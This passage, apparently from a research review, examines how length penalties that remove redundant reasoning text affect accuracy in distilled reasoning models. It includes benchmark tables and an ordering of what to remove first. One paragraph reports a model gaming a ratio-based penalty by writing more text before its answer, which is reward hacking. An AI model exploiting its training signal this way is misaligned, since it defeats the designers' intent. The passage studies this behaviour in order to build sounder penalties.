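| Model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 84.1% | 84.9% | 1,555 | 513 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 82.2% | 83.8% | 3,549 | 1,505 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 34.0% | 8,681 | 6,077 |
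| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 90.9% | 844 | 318 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 91.2% | 89.8% | 2,836 | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 52.3% | 53.2% | 7,241 | 5,025 |

Zhen and colleagues tested which kind of removal puts accuracy at risk by applying the penalties one after the other to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. This model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so gains from further training were less likely to hide a loss. They first penalised only text after the correct answer. Its share fell to 9% of the trace, and accuracy stayed nearly the same on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They then added the penalty for repetition before the answer. As that repetition decreased, accuracy fell, most of all on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern.

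The internal penalty was applied second, when the traces were already much shorter, so some of the loss may come from the total amount of compression. But the results with both penalties fit the asymmetry. On AIME 2024, where accuracy held up for both models, internal redundancy hardly changed, and nearly all the reduction in redundancy was in the text after the answer.

#### Why the two parts differ

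Part of the difference follows from the definition. A model that stopped at its first correct answer would have been right, so nothing after that point was needed. But only someone with the answer key can identify that point. A model that learns to stop at its first answer could stop at a wrong one it would otherwise have corrected, such as the 18 that the check in the rolls trace shows to be wrong. Accuracy held up in the first stage, so either such corrections are rare or the model still makes them. Chang and colleagues found that a small model seldom changed its first complete answer, which suggests they are rare.

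Text before the answer can affect the result even when it repeats something. Zhen and colleagues suggest that removing this text can leave a gap between two steps that is too wide for the model to cross. Harder problems have more such gaps, which would explain why performance fell most on AIME 2024.

The measure of internal redundancy may also have contributed to the loss of accuracy, because neighbouring passages can be similar without repeating each other. In the addition task described earlier, each running total looks much like the last but contains a new result. A penalty on similarity could lead a model to skip such steps. The loss of accuracy therefore shows that compressing the text before the answer is risky, but not that true restatements there were necessary.

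The two parts also interact during training. When Zhen and colleagues penalised only the text after the answer, traces became shorter at first and then grew again. The penalty depended on that text's share of the trace, which a model can reduce by writing more before the answer. For example, if 1,000 tokens follow the answer, increasing the text before it from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens cuts the share from 50% to 25% but doubles the length of the trace. Adding the internal penalty prevented this regrowth. APR counts the tokens after the answer instead, so writing more before the answer doesn't reduce its penalty, but a model could still avoid the penalty by doing its checking before it states an answer.

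### A safe order of removal

These results suggest starting with text that can no longer help and leaving the start of the trace until last:

1. **Loops.** A model that is repeating itself without reaching an answer has little to lose. In three models that Min and colleagues examined, 53 to 68% of the traces that the loop breaker ended would have given a wrong answer anyway, and still did. The others are a reason to require some confidence before stopping.
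2. **Text after a stable answer.** This is where most of the safe savings are. Since no answer key is available in ordinary use, a trial answer and a confidence threshold have to take its place. On hard problems it makes sense to keep one independent check.
3. **Repetition and dead ends before the answer.** Condensing these steps is safer than deleting them, because a repetitive sentence can contain a result that later steps need. The amount of compression should increase gradually, with accuracy measured on hard problems as well as easy ones.
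4. **The opening restatement.** It is usually a small part of a long trace, so removing it saves little, and it may help the model take in the question. A shorter version that keeps the relevant facts is a safer first step than deletion, and repeating the prompt could replace it in some cases.

Every stage needs an accuracy test with a high token limit. Under a low limit, shorter traces can score better simply because more of them finish, which can hide the loss of steps the model needed.
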